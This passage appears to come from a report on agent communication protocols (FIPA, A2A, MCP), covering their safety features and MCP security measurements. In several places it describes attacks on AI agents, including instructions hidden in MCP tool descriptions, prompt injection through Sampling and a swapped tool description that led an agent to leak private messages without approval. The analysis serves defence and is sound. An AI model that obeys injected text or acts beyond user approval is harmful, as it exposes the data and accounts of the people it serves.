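      (any ?x (and (= (price P-200) ?x) (< ?x 350))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology pump-trade
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id northfield-0412
  :reply-with cfp-1
  :reply-by 20261211T170000000Z)
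```

The performative "cfp" means "call for proposals". The content is a request for the supplier to sell 40 P-200 pumps at any unit price below $350, written in the logical notation given in the "language" field. The "ontology" field identifies a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "price" and "sell". The "protocol" field identifies the sequence of messages the agents will follow, "conversation-id" links those messages, and "reply-by" sets a deadline. The supplier would repeat "cfp-1" in the "in-reply-to" field of its answer. The two remaining fields redirect replies to another agent and describe how the content is encoded.

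The performative is the only required field in a FIPA message. An agent can leave out the sender to stay anonymous. None of the 13 fields holds a signature, so the sender field, like the From line of an email, doesn't prove who sent the message.

### The 22 acts

FIPA (2002) defines 22 performatives in a companion standard, the *Communicative Act Library*. Half of them would cover most business between Northfield and a supplier:

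| Act | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| request | Asks the receiver to do something |
| agree | Agrees to a request, perhaps on a condition |
| refuse | Declines |
| cfp | Invites proposals |
| propose | Offers to do something on stated terms |
| accept-proposal, reject-proposal | Answers an offer |
| inform | States that something is true |
| failure | Reports that it tried and did not succeed, with a reason |
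| cancel | Withdraws an earlier request |
| not-understood | Reports that it could not interpret a message, with a reason |

Most of the others are variations on these, such as asking whether something is true or asking for an action whenever a condition holds.

An agent could comply with the standard while supporting only one act, "not-understood". An agent sends it to assure the sender that the original message had no effect. If Northfield received a bare error, it would not know whether it could safely resend the order.

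A "cancel" message tells the other agent that the sender no longer wants the action, but the other agent is free to carry on. FIPA's procedure for cancelling a whole exchange does require a reply, either that the exchange is over or that the cancellation failed. However, the standard explicitly leaves open what happens to work already under way, such as a half-built pump.

### A contract-net exchange

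FIPA also standardised whole conversations. The contract net, which Smith and Davis had designed earlier, is a way to hand out work by inviting bids. As FIPA (2002) specifies it, Northfield's purchase would go like this:

1. Northfield's agent sends the call for proposals to three suppliers, with a deadline of 5 pm on 11 December.
2. The first supplier proposes 40 pumps for $12,000 in two weeks. The second proposes $13,200 in three days. The third refuses because it has none in stock.
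3. After the deadline, Northfield's agent compares the two offers. It sends "accept-proposal" to the first supplier and "reject-proposal" to the second. If another offer arrives late, the agent rejects it automatically and gives lateness as the reason.
4. The first supplier is now committed to the sale. When it has delivered the pumps, its agent sends an "inform" message to say so. If it can't deliver, it sends "failure" and the reason.

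This exchange gives the parties much more to refer to in a dispute than the JSON order to which a server replies "ok". The messages show what Northfield asked for, what the supplier offered, when the offer became binding and whether the supplier reported delivery. Of the six kinds of safety feature, FIPA offered commitment, material for a record, and a limited form of revocation. But nothing in the exchange shows that Okafor approved 40 pumps or that the agent had authority to spend $12,000. Since the messages are unsigned, either side could still accuse the other of altering its log.

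### What "inform" means

FIPA defined each act by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Its definition of "inform", where agent *i* tells agent *j* that *p* is true, has two parts:

```
inform(i, j, p)

  Precondition:     B_i p   and   not B_i ( Bif_j p  or  Uif_j p )
  Intended effect:  B_j p
```

"B_i p" means that *i* believes *p*. "Bif_j p" means that *j* believes either that *p* is true or that it is false, and "Uif_j p" means that *j* thinks one of the two is more likely but isn't sure. So the sender must believe *p* and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender aims to get the receiver to believe *p*, but whether the receiver does depends on how much it trusts the sender.

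Suppose the supplier's agent informs Northfield's agent that the pumps have left the warehouse. The supplier's agent conforms to the standard if it believes the pumps have left and has no reason to think Northfield's agent already has an opinion on whether they have.

This definition excludes some ordinary business. For example, a supplier's agent can't use "inform" to confirm at the end of a negotiation that "the price is $12,000", because it believes the buyer already knows. FIPA also assumed that agents are sincere. It acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but put those cases outside the standard's scope. Buyers and suppliers have such reasons in nearly every negotiation over price.

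FIPA formally defines "agree" as an "inform" whose content is that the sender intends to do the action. If a supplier agrees on Monday to deliver and changes its mind on Tuesday, Monday's message was true and broke no rule. FIPA's contract-net standard states in plain English that an accepted proposal binds the supplier, but the formal logic represents only the supplier's intention.

### Why nobody could check compliance

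Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program follows a standard like FIPA's. Checking the form of the program's messages is trivial, but checking their meaning requires establishing what the program believes and intends. Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute mental states of the kind FIPA used to programs.

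An investigator with full access to the supplier's software might find one table that marks the pumps as shipped and another that shows them on the shelf, while the part of the program that writes messages reads neither. The investigator could describe all of this precisely and still have no grounds for saying which of it is the agent's belief. In practice, the supplier is unlikely to give Northfield its code. An agent run by a language model is no easier to examine, since its owner may not know what it "believes" either.

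Singh made a similar objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Organisations build their agents differently, so there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe. A standard whose rules refer to beliefs therefore can't settle a dispute between agents.

Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a form of knowledge that can be computed. A program "knows" *p* if *p* is true in every state of the whole system that is consistent with the program's variables and its current point in its code. Ordinary program verification can then check whether a sender knew what it asserted. He demonstrated this on a language with four acts, two of which, "commit" and "refrain", bind the sender to do or not do something. He noted that KQML and FIPA had no such acts. His method works when one organisation can inspect every program in the system. It is much less useful to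 Northfield, which would need a model of its supplier's software as well as its own.

### Public commitments

The alternative was to define messages by what they publicly oblige the sender to do. Researchers write a commitment as

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. The first supplier's proposal would create this one:

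```
C(supplier, Northfield, Northfield pays $12,000, supplier delivers 40 pumps)
```

When Northfield pays, the condition is met and the supplier owes the pumps outright. Delivery discharges the commitment, and if the agreed date passes without a delivery, the supplier has violated it. The supplier could pass the job to another company, or Northfield could release the supplier, but either step takes a further message, so neither side can alter the commitment by privately changing its mind.

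Commitments support accountability better than beliefs do because an auditor could work out who owes what from the messages and the evidence of payment and delivery, without inspecting either program. If a line hidden in a catalogue had tricked Northfield's agent into accepting 40 pumps, the acceptance would bind Northfield as much as a considered one, unless Northfield could show that the agent lacked authority to accept. Commitments do need the protections that FIPA left out, because an auditor must know who sent a message to determine whom it binds.

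By 2011 the specialists had largely accepted this view. After nearly two years of exchanging position papers, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) agreed in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that meaning in open systems has to rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, that FIPA's definitions do not suit open settings, and that commitment is an important concept for replacing them. Munindar Singh, who had made the case in the 1990s, was one of the nine authors.

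They disagreed about much else. Jones and Artikis doubted that commitments alone were enough. Dignum warned that flexible, meaning-based protocols take more computation, and said designers should ask whether an application needs them. Singh thought researchers should stop trying to design one general-purpose language, because the same message means different things in different trades.

Chopra also described a practical problem, which is that messages can cross on the way, so two honest parties may end up with different views of what is owed. If the supplier withdraws its offer at the moment Northfield accepts it, Northfield's log records a binding sale and the supplier's does not. He had worked out rules to prevent such mismatches, but somebody had to build them into software that ordinary programmers would use. The group conceded that its field's influence had been "somewhat muted". FIPA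 kept its belief-based definitions, so the more accountable version of agent communication never became a standard.

### Why FIPA stayed in the laboratory

JSON over HTTP beat SOAP, but it hardly competed with FIPA's language, since few companies ever had to choose between the two. FIPA's users were mostly researchers, while businesses that wanted their programs to exchange orders were looking at web services.

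JADE, a free Java toolkit, was the usual way to build FIPA agents. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE did not explicitly take the meaning of FIPA's messages into account. It delivered a message labelled "inform", for example, and the programmer decided what to do about it. The add-on introduced some checks, such as rejecting an "inform" whose content was an action instead of a statement. But most JADE users did not deploy the formal logic that FIPA had specified.

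Shared vocabularies were a heavier burden than the logic. Before Northfield's agent could use the "pump-trade" ontology, every supplier had to accept the same definitions, such as whether "price" includes freight and whether "deliver" means to the gate or to the pumping station. Someone had to write the definitions in a formal notation, persuade competing suppliers to adopt them and keep them current. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, blame the same two difficulties, agreement and annotation, for the failure of the Semantic Web, a later attempt to label the web's contents so that agents could read them.

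Petrova and colleagues also think the main obstacle was the agents, because the programs of 2002 could not do enough to make a common language worthwhile. A purchasing agent that only compares prices in a fixed format can work from a price list and doesn't need a language based on speech act theory.

In the survey's 2026 update, they also counted publications. Papers that mentioned FIPA's language or agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000 computer science works. Papers on semantic web services peaked at about 143 in 2008. "Agentic AI" reached 807 in the first five months of 2026. These figures measure researchers' attention, not working systems, but they fit the other evidence. Interest in FIPA was already falling a year after its standards were finished, and researchers moved first to web services with formal descriptions, not to plain JSON.

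Few people lost protection when FIPA's agent language fell out of use, because hardly any buyers had relied on a FIPA agent's promise. But a worked-out design for stating offers, acceptances and refusals disappeared with it, as did the habit of asking what a message commits its sender to.

### How A2A works

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, two months later. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, describe its main parts. An agent publishes an "agent card", a JSON document that gives its abilities and the address for reaching it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message with one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. Northfield's request might look like this, with some fields left out:

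```
{
  "messageId": "m-1",
  "contextId": "northfield-0412",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please quote for 40 P-200 pumps, delivered to our
               depot. We need your answer by 5 pm on Friday." }
  ]
}
```

If the supplier's agent can answer at once, it replies with a message. Otherwise it creates a task with an identifier, and Northfield's agent can follow its progress:

```
{
  "id": "task-881",
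  "contextId": "northfield-0412",
  "status": {
    "state": "input-required",
    "message": "Do you need the 230-volt or the 400-volt motor?"
  }
}
```

A task pauses as "input-required" until Northfield answers, or as "auth-required" until Northfield supplies credentials. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Neither agent sees how the other works, which suits companies that want to keep their methods private.

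The supplier can choose to sign its agent card, which lets Northfield detect whether the card has been altered. The signature covers only the description of the agent, and A2A's ordinary messages and tasks have no signature. The supplier identifies callers by the usual web credentials, such as OAuth tokens. If the supplier sends a signed card and then an unsigned quote, Northfield can prove what the supplier's agent claimed it could do, but not what it offered.

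A2A's closest rival was IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which is unrelated to the shopping protocol with the same initials. IBM launched it in March 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation as well. That August, its developers announced that they would stop working on it separately and join A2A. Merging was easier because both protocols were only months old and had few users who would need to switch.

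A2A has since reached version 1.0. Predoaia and colleagues reported in July 2026 that, among the agent protocols proposed since 2024, A2A and MCP had gained the most traction with developers. They judged this by reported adoption and by stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars indicate approval more than use, and they don't measure how often agents from different companies give each other work. Most published systems that use both protocols use MCP to reach tools and A2A to reach other agents.

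### What A2A kept and what it left to prose

| FIPA field | In A2A |
|---|---|
| performative | No field; the model infers the act from the text |
| sender | Credentials on the web request |
| receiver | The address to which the request goes |
| reply-to | An optional address for progress updates |
| content | Message parts |
| language, encoding | A media type, such as "application/json" |
| ontology | No field; the agent card describes skills in prose |
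| protocol | One task lifecycle for all kinds of work |
| conversation-id | Context and task identifiers |
| reply-with, in-reply-to | Message and task identifiers |
| reply-by | No field; the deadline goes in the text |

A2A kept nearly everything a program needs to route messages and match replies. It also improved on FIPA's sender field, because a credential that the supplier checks is better evidence of identity than a name the sender typed. The three fields it dropped outright told the receiver how to interpret the message and when to answer it.

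The acts divide in a similar way:

| FIPA act | In A2A |
|---|---|
| refuse | Task state "rejected" |
| failure | Task state "failed" |
| inform, to report that work is done | Task state "completed" |
| cancel | A cancel request, which the other agent can decline |
| not-understood | An error code for a malformed request; for unclear wording, perhaps a question |
| agree | No equivalent; "working" shows only that the task is under way |
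| cfp, propose, accept-proposal, reject-proposal | No equivalent; the text has to express them |

A2A can report a task's progress, but it has no standard way to make or accept an offer. Suppose the supplier's agent completes the task with the sentence "We can do 40 at $300 each." Northfield's agent may treat this as an offer it can accept, when the supplier's agent was only giving an estimate. The message is valid A2A under either reading, and the task is "completed" in both cases. In FIPA's language, the label "propose" would have marked the message as an offer. Two companies can put their own labels in a structured data part, but other companies' agents will not be able to interpret them.

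### Tests of old and new designs

Predoaia and colleagues compared the burden on developers by building the same system twice, once with MCP and once with A2A. In the system, four agents turned a written description of a subject into a formal software model. One agent coordinated the work, another wrote the model, a third checked the model's grammar with a parser, and a fourth used a language model to check it against the description. If a check failed, the writing agent tried again with the feedback, up to a set number of attempts. The team assessed both versions on seven requirements, including agent discovery, long conversations, monitoring and access control.

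The MCP version was lighter and simpler to coordinate, but the developers had to write their own code to remember conversations and manage tasks. A2A provided both but was substantially more complex to build with. The team presents this as an experience report on one narrow task, and they didn't measure how either version would perform between companies that distrust each other. Still, developers faced much the same choice between SOAP and REST. A2A is much leaner than FIPA, but it could lose users to MCP, which is leaner still and which many developers already have installed.

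*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features of 18 agent protocols into three layers, which deal with delivering a message, giving it a readable structure and making sure that both sides mean the same thing. Most handle the first two increasingly well but offer little for the third. In the paper's example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, whereas the protocols deliver the request correctly but have no procedure for noticing the ambiguity. Developers make up for this with prompts and custom code, which other companies' agents can't see. A2A has an "input-required" state that an agent can use to ask which Springfield, but it doesn't require the agent to ask.

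In *G2CP*, Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026) tested whether older ideas help language models. Their agents do industrial maintenance and send each other performatives such as REQUEST and INFORM. The content of each message is an exact query, rather than prose, on a shared database of parts, faults and repairs. One query might start from bearing B-4521 and follow every "addressed by" link. Each performative also creates a commitment. An agent that sends INFORM commits to its result being in the database, and the receiver can check this by running the same query. This avoids Wooldridge's problem because the receiver doesn't need to know what the sender believed.

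On 500 constructed scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the agents used 73 percent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) to communicate than agents that wrote free text, and completed tasks 34 percent more accurately. Errors also stopped spreading from one agent to the next. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of these large gains came from the performatives and how much from exact queries. The design depends on one database that all the agents share, with every part identified in advance. That removes the ontology problem inside a single factory, but Northfield and its supplier have no such database. A REQUEST in this system also commits the receiver to answer, which an independent supplier would not accept.

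Wooldridge also returned to the subject in a 2025 position paper with La Malfa and colleagues. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* argues that many systems built from several language models use the vocabulary of agent research but lack much of what the words stood for, including real autonomy, social interaction and structured communication.

### Whether language models make formal meaning unnecessary

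In Petrova and colleagues' account, the work of establishing meaning has moved over the past three decades from FIPA's agent platform to the Semantic Web's data, and now to the language model. If a model can read "40 P-200s at the depot by Friday week" as well as a clerk can, agents don't need a committee's definition of "deliver". This is a strong argument against ontologies, which took the most work of any part of FIPA's approach and were the part companies were least likely to agree on. Northfield's agent can now request a quote from a supplier it has never dealt with, which no FIPA agent could do without a shared vocabulary.

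The argument is much weaker for commitments. A model's reading of a message is private, just as a FIPA agent's belief was. If the two companies' models read the same sentence differently, there is no third reading that both companies have agreed to accept, and either model might read it differently another day. Prose also mixes the act with the content, so a model can mistake a hidden line in a supplier's document for an acceptance or an instruction. When the act has its own field, ordinary code can refuse to treat anything else as an acceptance. Misunderstanding is already a practical problem. Ben Khaled and Monticolo cite a study that traced 43 percent of failures in multi-agent systems to miscommunication rather than to mistakes by individual agents.

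Agents can describe the pumps in prose and put the promise in a few fixed fields. Without any theory of belief, a company can mark a message as an offer, give it an expiry date and sign it. A2A lets an agent declare extensions on its card, and AP2 can run as one, but a supplier whose card lists none can still answer in prose.

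## How the Model Context Protocol gained and dropped safety features

An agent that receives a task through A2A usually needs tools to carry it out, and it commonly reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without requiring servers to check who was calling them. Later versions added logins through OAuth and a way to ask the user for confirmation. The July 2026 version tightened the login rules but began to retire three older features, one of which depended on a person's approval.

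### How an agent calls a tool

The host in MCP is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a purchasing agent. A server is a program that offers tools, and sometimes data or ready-made prompts. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with servers. A server can run on the user's computer, where the host starts it directly, or on a remote machine that the client reaches over HTTP.

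Suppose the pump supplier runs a remote MCP server. Northfield's agent would order from it like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English, and the fields it needs, such as "item" and "quantity".
2. The host adds these descriptions to the model's input, next to Okafor's instructions.
3. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass.
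4. The host may ask Okafor to approve the call. The client then sends it.
5. The server enters the order in the supplier's sales system and returns the result, which the model reads.

Under the July 2026 version, the client's message in step 4 looks roughly like this, with some required fields left out:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: place_order

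{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": { "item": "P-200 pump", "quantity": 40 },
    "_meta": { "clientInfo": { "name": "northfield-buyer" } }
  } }
```

This is the same short JSON order with a bearer token, in a standard wrapper. The wrapper has no standard field for a spending limit or Okafor's approval. The name "northfield-buyer" does not prove who sent the order. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that senders report these names themselves and that servers should not rely on them for security decisions.

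Tool descriptions are a separate weakness. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the model reads them as trusted text before it decides what to do, so a dishonest server can hide instructions in them.

### Why MCP spread

Connecting ten AI applications to 20 services could take 200 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduces this to ten clients and 20 servers. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) credits the idea partly to the Language Server Protocol, which did the same for programming languages and code editors.

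OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted MCP by spring 2025, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*. Padilla attributes the fast adoption to how little work a developer needs to do to put an existing database or cloud service behind an MCP server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. Some evidence of real use comes from Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, which reported that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on its service.

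Developers had mostly been writing their own connectors before MCP, so it did not have to displace a richer protocol. Like SNMP, MCP gained and dropped safety features as the protocol itself changed.

### Login rules in five versions

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that oversees MCP, the protocol's designers were thinking of a single application exchanging messages with a program on the same computer. The operating system had already logged the user in, so a second login would have added little. That reasoning no longer applied once companies put MCP servers on the internet.

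| Version | Main change to identity, authority or approval |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | A framework for logins based on OAuth 2.1; labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server; servers can ask the user a question |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued a login response |

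OAuth 2.1 is an IETF draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) traces how MCP's use of OAuth 2.1 became stricter with each version.

The June 2025 change deals with dishonest servers. Suppose Northfield's agent uses the pump supplier's server and a free weather server. If the weather server obtained a token that the supplier accepts, its owner could order pumps on Northfield's account. Since June 2025, the client has had to name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. The MCP project's change list gives this danger as the reason. But the token is still a bearer token, because MCP's core rules do not require proof of possession.

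The November 2025 change concerns how a client identifies itself to an OAuth login server. A program normally has to be registered with the server before it can receive tokens, but MCP has too many clients and servers for people to register each pair by hand. At first, clients registered themselves automatically, which made it easy for a program to sign up under a false name. Under the newer method, the client gives a web address, such as `https://northfield.example/agent.json`, and the login server fetches a description of the client from there. To use that identity, a program's owner has to control the address, much as DKIM ties an email to a domain. The July 2026 version formally deprecated automatic registration, 16 months after MCP had brought this little-used part of OAuth into wide use.

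The July 2026 change prevents a mix-up in which a client that deals with many login servers is tricked into giving a malicious server a login code issued by a legitimate one. The client now has to record which login server it expects and compare that with the name in the response. But login servers "should" include their name and don't have to. If a server omits its name and has never announced that it supplies one, the client continues the login without the comparison. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a later version is expected to make the name compulsory.

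These are repairs to how MCP uses OAuth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* says they introduce no fundamentally new ideas. None of them gives the supplier evidence about a particular order.

### What "optional" means

MCP's current rules make authorization optional, so a server that accepts calls from anybody complies with the standard. A remote server that checks its callers "should" use the OAuth framework, but it can use a fixed password or API key instead. The strict rules, such as the requirement to reject tokens issued for another server, apply only to servers that use the framework.

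There are good reasons to make authorization optional. A public weather service doesn't need to identify its users, and a program on the user's own computer can take its credentials from that computer. But the same standard also covers servers that can delete customer records, where optional authorization is a risk.

The rules on approval have even less force. The 2025 specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The supplier's server receives the same message whether Okafor clicked "allow", she gave blanket permission last month, or the host never asked her. The Model Context Protocol project kept this caveat in a draft of the July 2026 specification.

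Protocols can't be used to inspect another company's software, which was also the problem with FIPA's rules about belief, but they can require evidence. AP2, for example, requires a signature on a purchase, and MCP could have included an optional field for a signature.

The labels introduced in March 2025 are similarly weak. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, which helps a host decide when to interrupt the user. But the server writes its own labels, so under the specification, hosts must distrust them unless they already trust the server.

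### The end of sessions

Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake in which they agreed on a protocol version and listed their abilities. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. This design suited two programs on one computer, but a large web service runs on many machines. Either each client had to keep returning to the machine that held its session, or all the machines had to share a database of sessions. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* calls this one of the main criticisms of the protocol.

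The new version has no handshake or session. Each request contains everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. IP and HTTP already worked this way decades earlier.

Some of the consequences are good for safety. A session number worked rather like a bearer token on servers that relied on it, and Akamai credits the new version with ending the hijacking of protocol sessions. The change also did little to weaken identification, because MCP had never defined how to connect a session to a person or company.

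Companies also gained a way to block specific tools. The tool's name now appears in the HTTP headers as well as the body, so a gateway, which inspects a company's traffic, can block `place_order` without parsing the JSON. The server must reject a request whose headers and body name different tools. Without that check, an attacker could put a permitted tool in the headers for the gateway to read and a blocked one in the body for the server to run. Signature wrapping attacks on SOAP software exploited the same kind of mismatch.

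Many servers still have to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They can now return an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back on later calls. The maintainers have found that this often works better than hidden session data because the model can read the identifier and use it with other tools. But if the server does not check that the caller owns the basket, anyone who learns the identifier can open it. Akamai warns that this approach could expose customer records if developers do not secure the data.

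The new version also dropped a feature that let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed, if the server supported it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) instead instructs the client to resend the request under a new number. A repeated order then looks like a new one, so the supplier has to add its own idempotency key to the tool to avoid shipping the pumps twice.

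### How a server asks for confirmation

The redesign changed how servers ask the user a question, which MCP calls elicitation. The server used to send its question over a connection that stayed open. Now it answers the tool call with a request for more information:

```
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "type": "elicitation",
      "message": "Order 40 P-200 pumps for $12,000?",
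      "schema": { "type": "boolean" }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJvcmRlci..."
}
```

The host shows Okafor the question. The client then repeats the original call with her answer and the `requestState` value, which shows whichever machine receives the call how far the order had progressed. A server may ask questions only while it is handling a request from the client, so it can no longer send her unsolicited prompts. Earlier versions recommended this limit but did not require it.

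The leaner protocol made it easier for servers to ask for approval. Supabase, which hosts databases, ran its MCP server without sessions, so it could not easily support elicitation under the old design. In the protocol's release announcement, Supabase's head of product said its tools would now be able to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting.

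The confirmation is useful to an honest buyer, but it is poor evidence in a dispute because the supplier receives the word "true" from Northfield's software, without Okafor's signature. A badly written host could send "true" without her approval.

### Roots, Sampling and Logging

The July version also deprecated three features from the early design, meaning they still work but new software should not adopt them. Each had some connection to safety.

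| Feature | What it did | Related safety feature | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | The client told a server which folders to work in | Authority | Name the folders in the tool call or the server's settings |
| Sampling | A server asked the host's model to write something, subject to the user's approval | Approval | The server pays for its own access to a model |
| Logging | A server sent log messages to the client | Record | The local error log, or OpenTelemetry |

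OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting logs and timings from software.

Van Gent (2026) makes the case for deprecation in SEP-2577, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, one of the numbered proposals through which MCP changes. He argues that MCP should stay small and that every feature in its core burdens everyone who builds a client or server. He reports that MCP's core contributors had identified roots, sampling and logging at a meeting as having the "weakest adoption-to-complexity ratio".

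He writes that a correct implementation of Sampling requires "human-in-the-loop approval, model selection logic, security considerations" and, since late 2025, support for repeated tool calls. He concludes that this complexity "has contributed to low client adoption". He does not argue that approval is undesirable, and hosts must still get consent before they call a tool. But the approval requirement did count against Sampling, much as the work of configuring parties had counted against secure SNMPv2.

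### The maintainers' case

The maintainers have a good answer on Roots. The specification offered the client's list of folders only as "informational guidance", so a server never had to stay inside them. Confinement has to come from the operating system. The list also gave a possibly hostile server information about the user's files. An Agentic AI Foundation article describes Roots as an early concept that helped define workspace boundaries, but Roots did not enforce them.

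Van Gent also argues that removing Sampling would make MCP safer. Sampling lets a server send text to the user's model, which an attacker can use for prompt injection and to extract private data. Approval was the defence against these attacks, whereas removing Sampling would eliminate this route altogether.

The replacement has a drawback that the proposal does not discuss. Under Sampling, the user was supposed to see the prompt and decide what the server could learn from the answer. If the supplier's server sends Northfield's data straight to a model company, Okafor has no such control and may never know it happened. But servers could always do this, and Van Gent reports that few clients supported Sampling. Most users therefore lose a protection that the protocol specified but their software never offered.

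The proposal argues that OpenTelemetry and ordinary error logs are mature, widely used and better suited to the job than Logging. That is true for a company that runs both the client and the server. But if the supplier runs the server, the supplier decides where its OpenTelemetry records go. Logging gave Northfield a standard way to receive messages from the supplier's server, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, from the official Python kit, confirms that nothing in the protocol replaces it. The loss is limited because the supplier chose what those messages contained, so they were never an independent record.

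The July version did improve record-keeping in another way, by standardizing the names of the fields that hold trace identifiers, which are numbers used to track one piece of work across programs. If Northfield's host starts a trace, the client, the supplier's server and the supplier's stock system can all attach the same number to their logs. Someone investigating the 40 pumps could then match the entries. Several tools already did this, but standard names let tools from different makers work together. Because the fields are optional and unsigned, they are more useful when people are cooperating than when they accuse each other of lying.

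Finally, the maintainers point out that nobody has to move quickly. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says the three features will remain at least until the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may last longer. This is an improvement for the project, which once added a feature in March 2025 and removed it in June. It did remove two small pieces immediately: the message for setting the level of detail in logs, which is now a field on each request, and the notice that a list of folders had changed.

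Van Gent considered making the features optional extensions instead, but rejected this because existing software would have needed complicated changes to treat the features as absent unless both sides asked for them.

The evidence on adoption is the weakest part of the case. The proposal refers to a table of which clients support each feature but gives no totals. According to the Model Context Protocol project's new policy on retiring features, the project has no shared data on use and for now relies on the word of the people who maintain the software kits. They are in a good position to know, but they also do the work of supporting these features. In May the maintainers announced that removing any of the three features would require a separate proposal. The final policy does not require one, so Sampling or Logging could be removed without another round of public proposals.

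### What the NSA found in May 2026

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a review that came out two months before the redesign, concludes that adoption has outrun the security model, and compares MCP with early web protocols that left too much for developers to decide. Its findings cover most of the six kinds of safety feature:

- Identity: MCP did not define how to connect a session to an identity, and many products omitted authentication entirely.
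- Authority: products that did authenticate callers often failed to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. MCP had no standard way to exchange such roles at the start of a connection.
- Approval: some products could not turn a user's approvals into fixed rules. A server could also change what its tools did after the user had approved it, often without a new prompt.
- Revocation: MCP relied on bearer tokens but did not require developers to expire, replace or revoke them.
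- Record: MCP left audit logs to developers, many of whom kept none or stored only basic operating data.

The finding on approval is the hardest to fix with better logins. In one demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted messaging server and a hostile one. The hostile server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it and later substituted a malicious one. The agent then disclosed private messages without asking the user, which could have happened even if both servers had valid credentials.

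The NSA recommends adding digital signatures, expiry times and protection against replayed requests to the JSON messages. It also recommends logging every tool call with its exact values and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. These measures would give Northfield and its supplier much of the evidence in the signed order. The two would first have to agree on a format, because MCP does not specify one.

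The July version addressed part of this criticism. It removed sessions, tied client credentials to the login server that issued them, and explained how to request and protect the tokens that renew a login. It did not require authentication or add signatures to tool calls, and it still has nothing like a signed receipt.

### How many servers check their callers

Zhou and colleagues made the most informative count of MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet scans, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one error.

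Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41 percent) offered their tools without any authentication. Another 2,428 (30 percent) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29 percent) used a fixed token or API key. Most of the open servers that the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

Padilla reported a much higher figure in August 2026: 92 percent of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth. He had gathered addresses from 11 sources and confirmed 640 servers, from which he tested the 414. The servers without OAuth were not necessarily open, because they may still have required an API key. By the same measure, 70 percent of Zhou's servers lacked OAuth. The samples also differ, and the population changes fast. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 42 percent were gone three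 days later.

Two security companies, Wiz and Knostic, measured what an anonymous caller could do. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* distinguishes listing a server's tools from using them. A well-secured server may let anyone see the list but still refuse anonymous calls to the tools. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, written for Knostic, tests only whether the tools can be listed.

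| Study | Servers examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | No authentication of any kind | 41% |
| Padilla | 414 | No OAuth | 92% |
| Wiz | Not stated | Full list of tools open to anyone | About 70% |
| Wiz | Not stated | Real data returned to anonymous callers | About 42% |
| Goldberg | 119, from 1,862 found | List of tools open to anyone | 100% |

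These studies cover servers that a stranger can find on the internet. They omit servers on private networks and users' own computers, which may be the majority.

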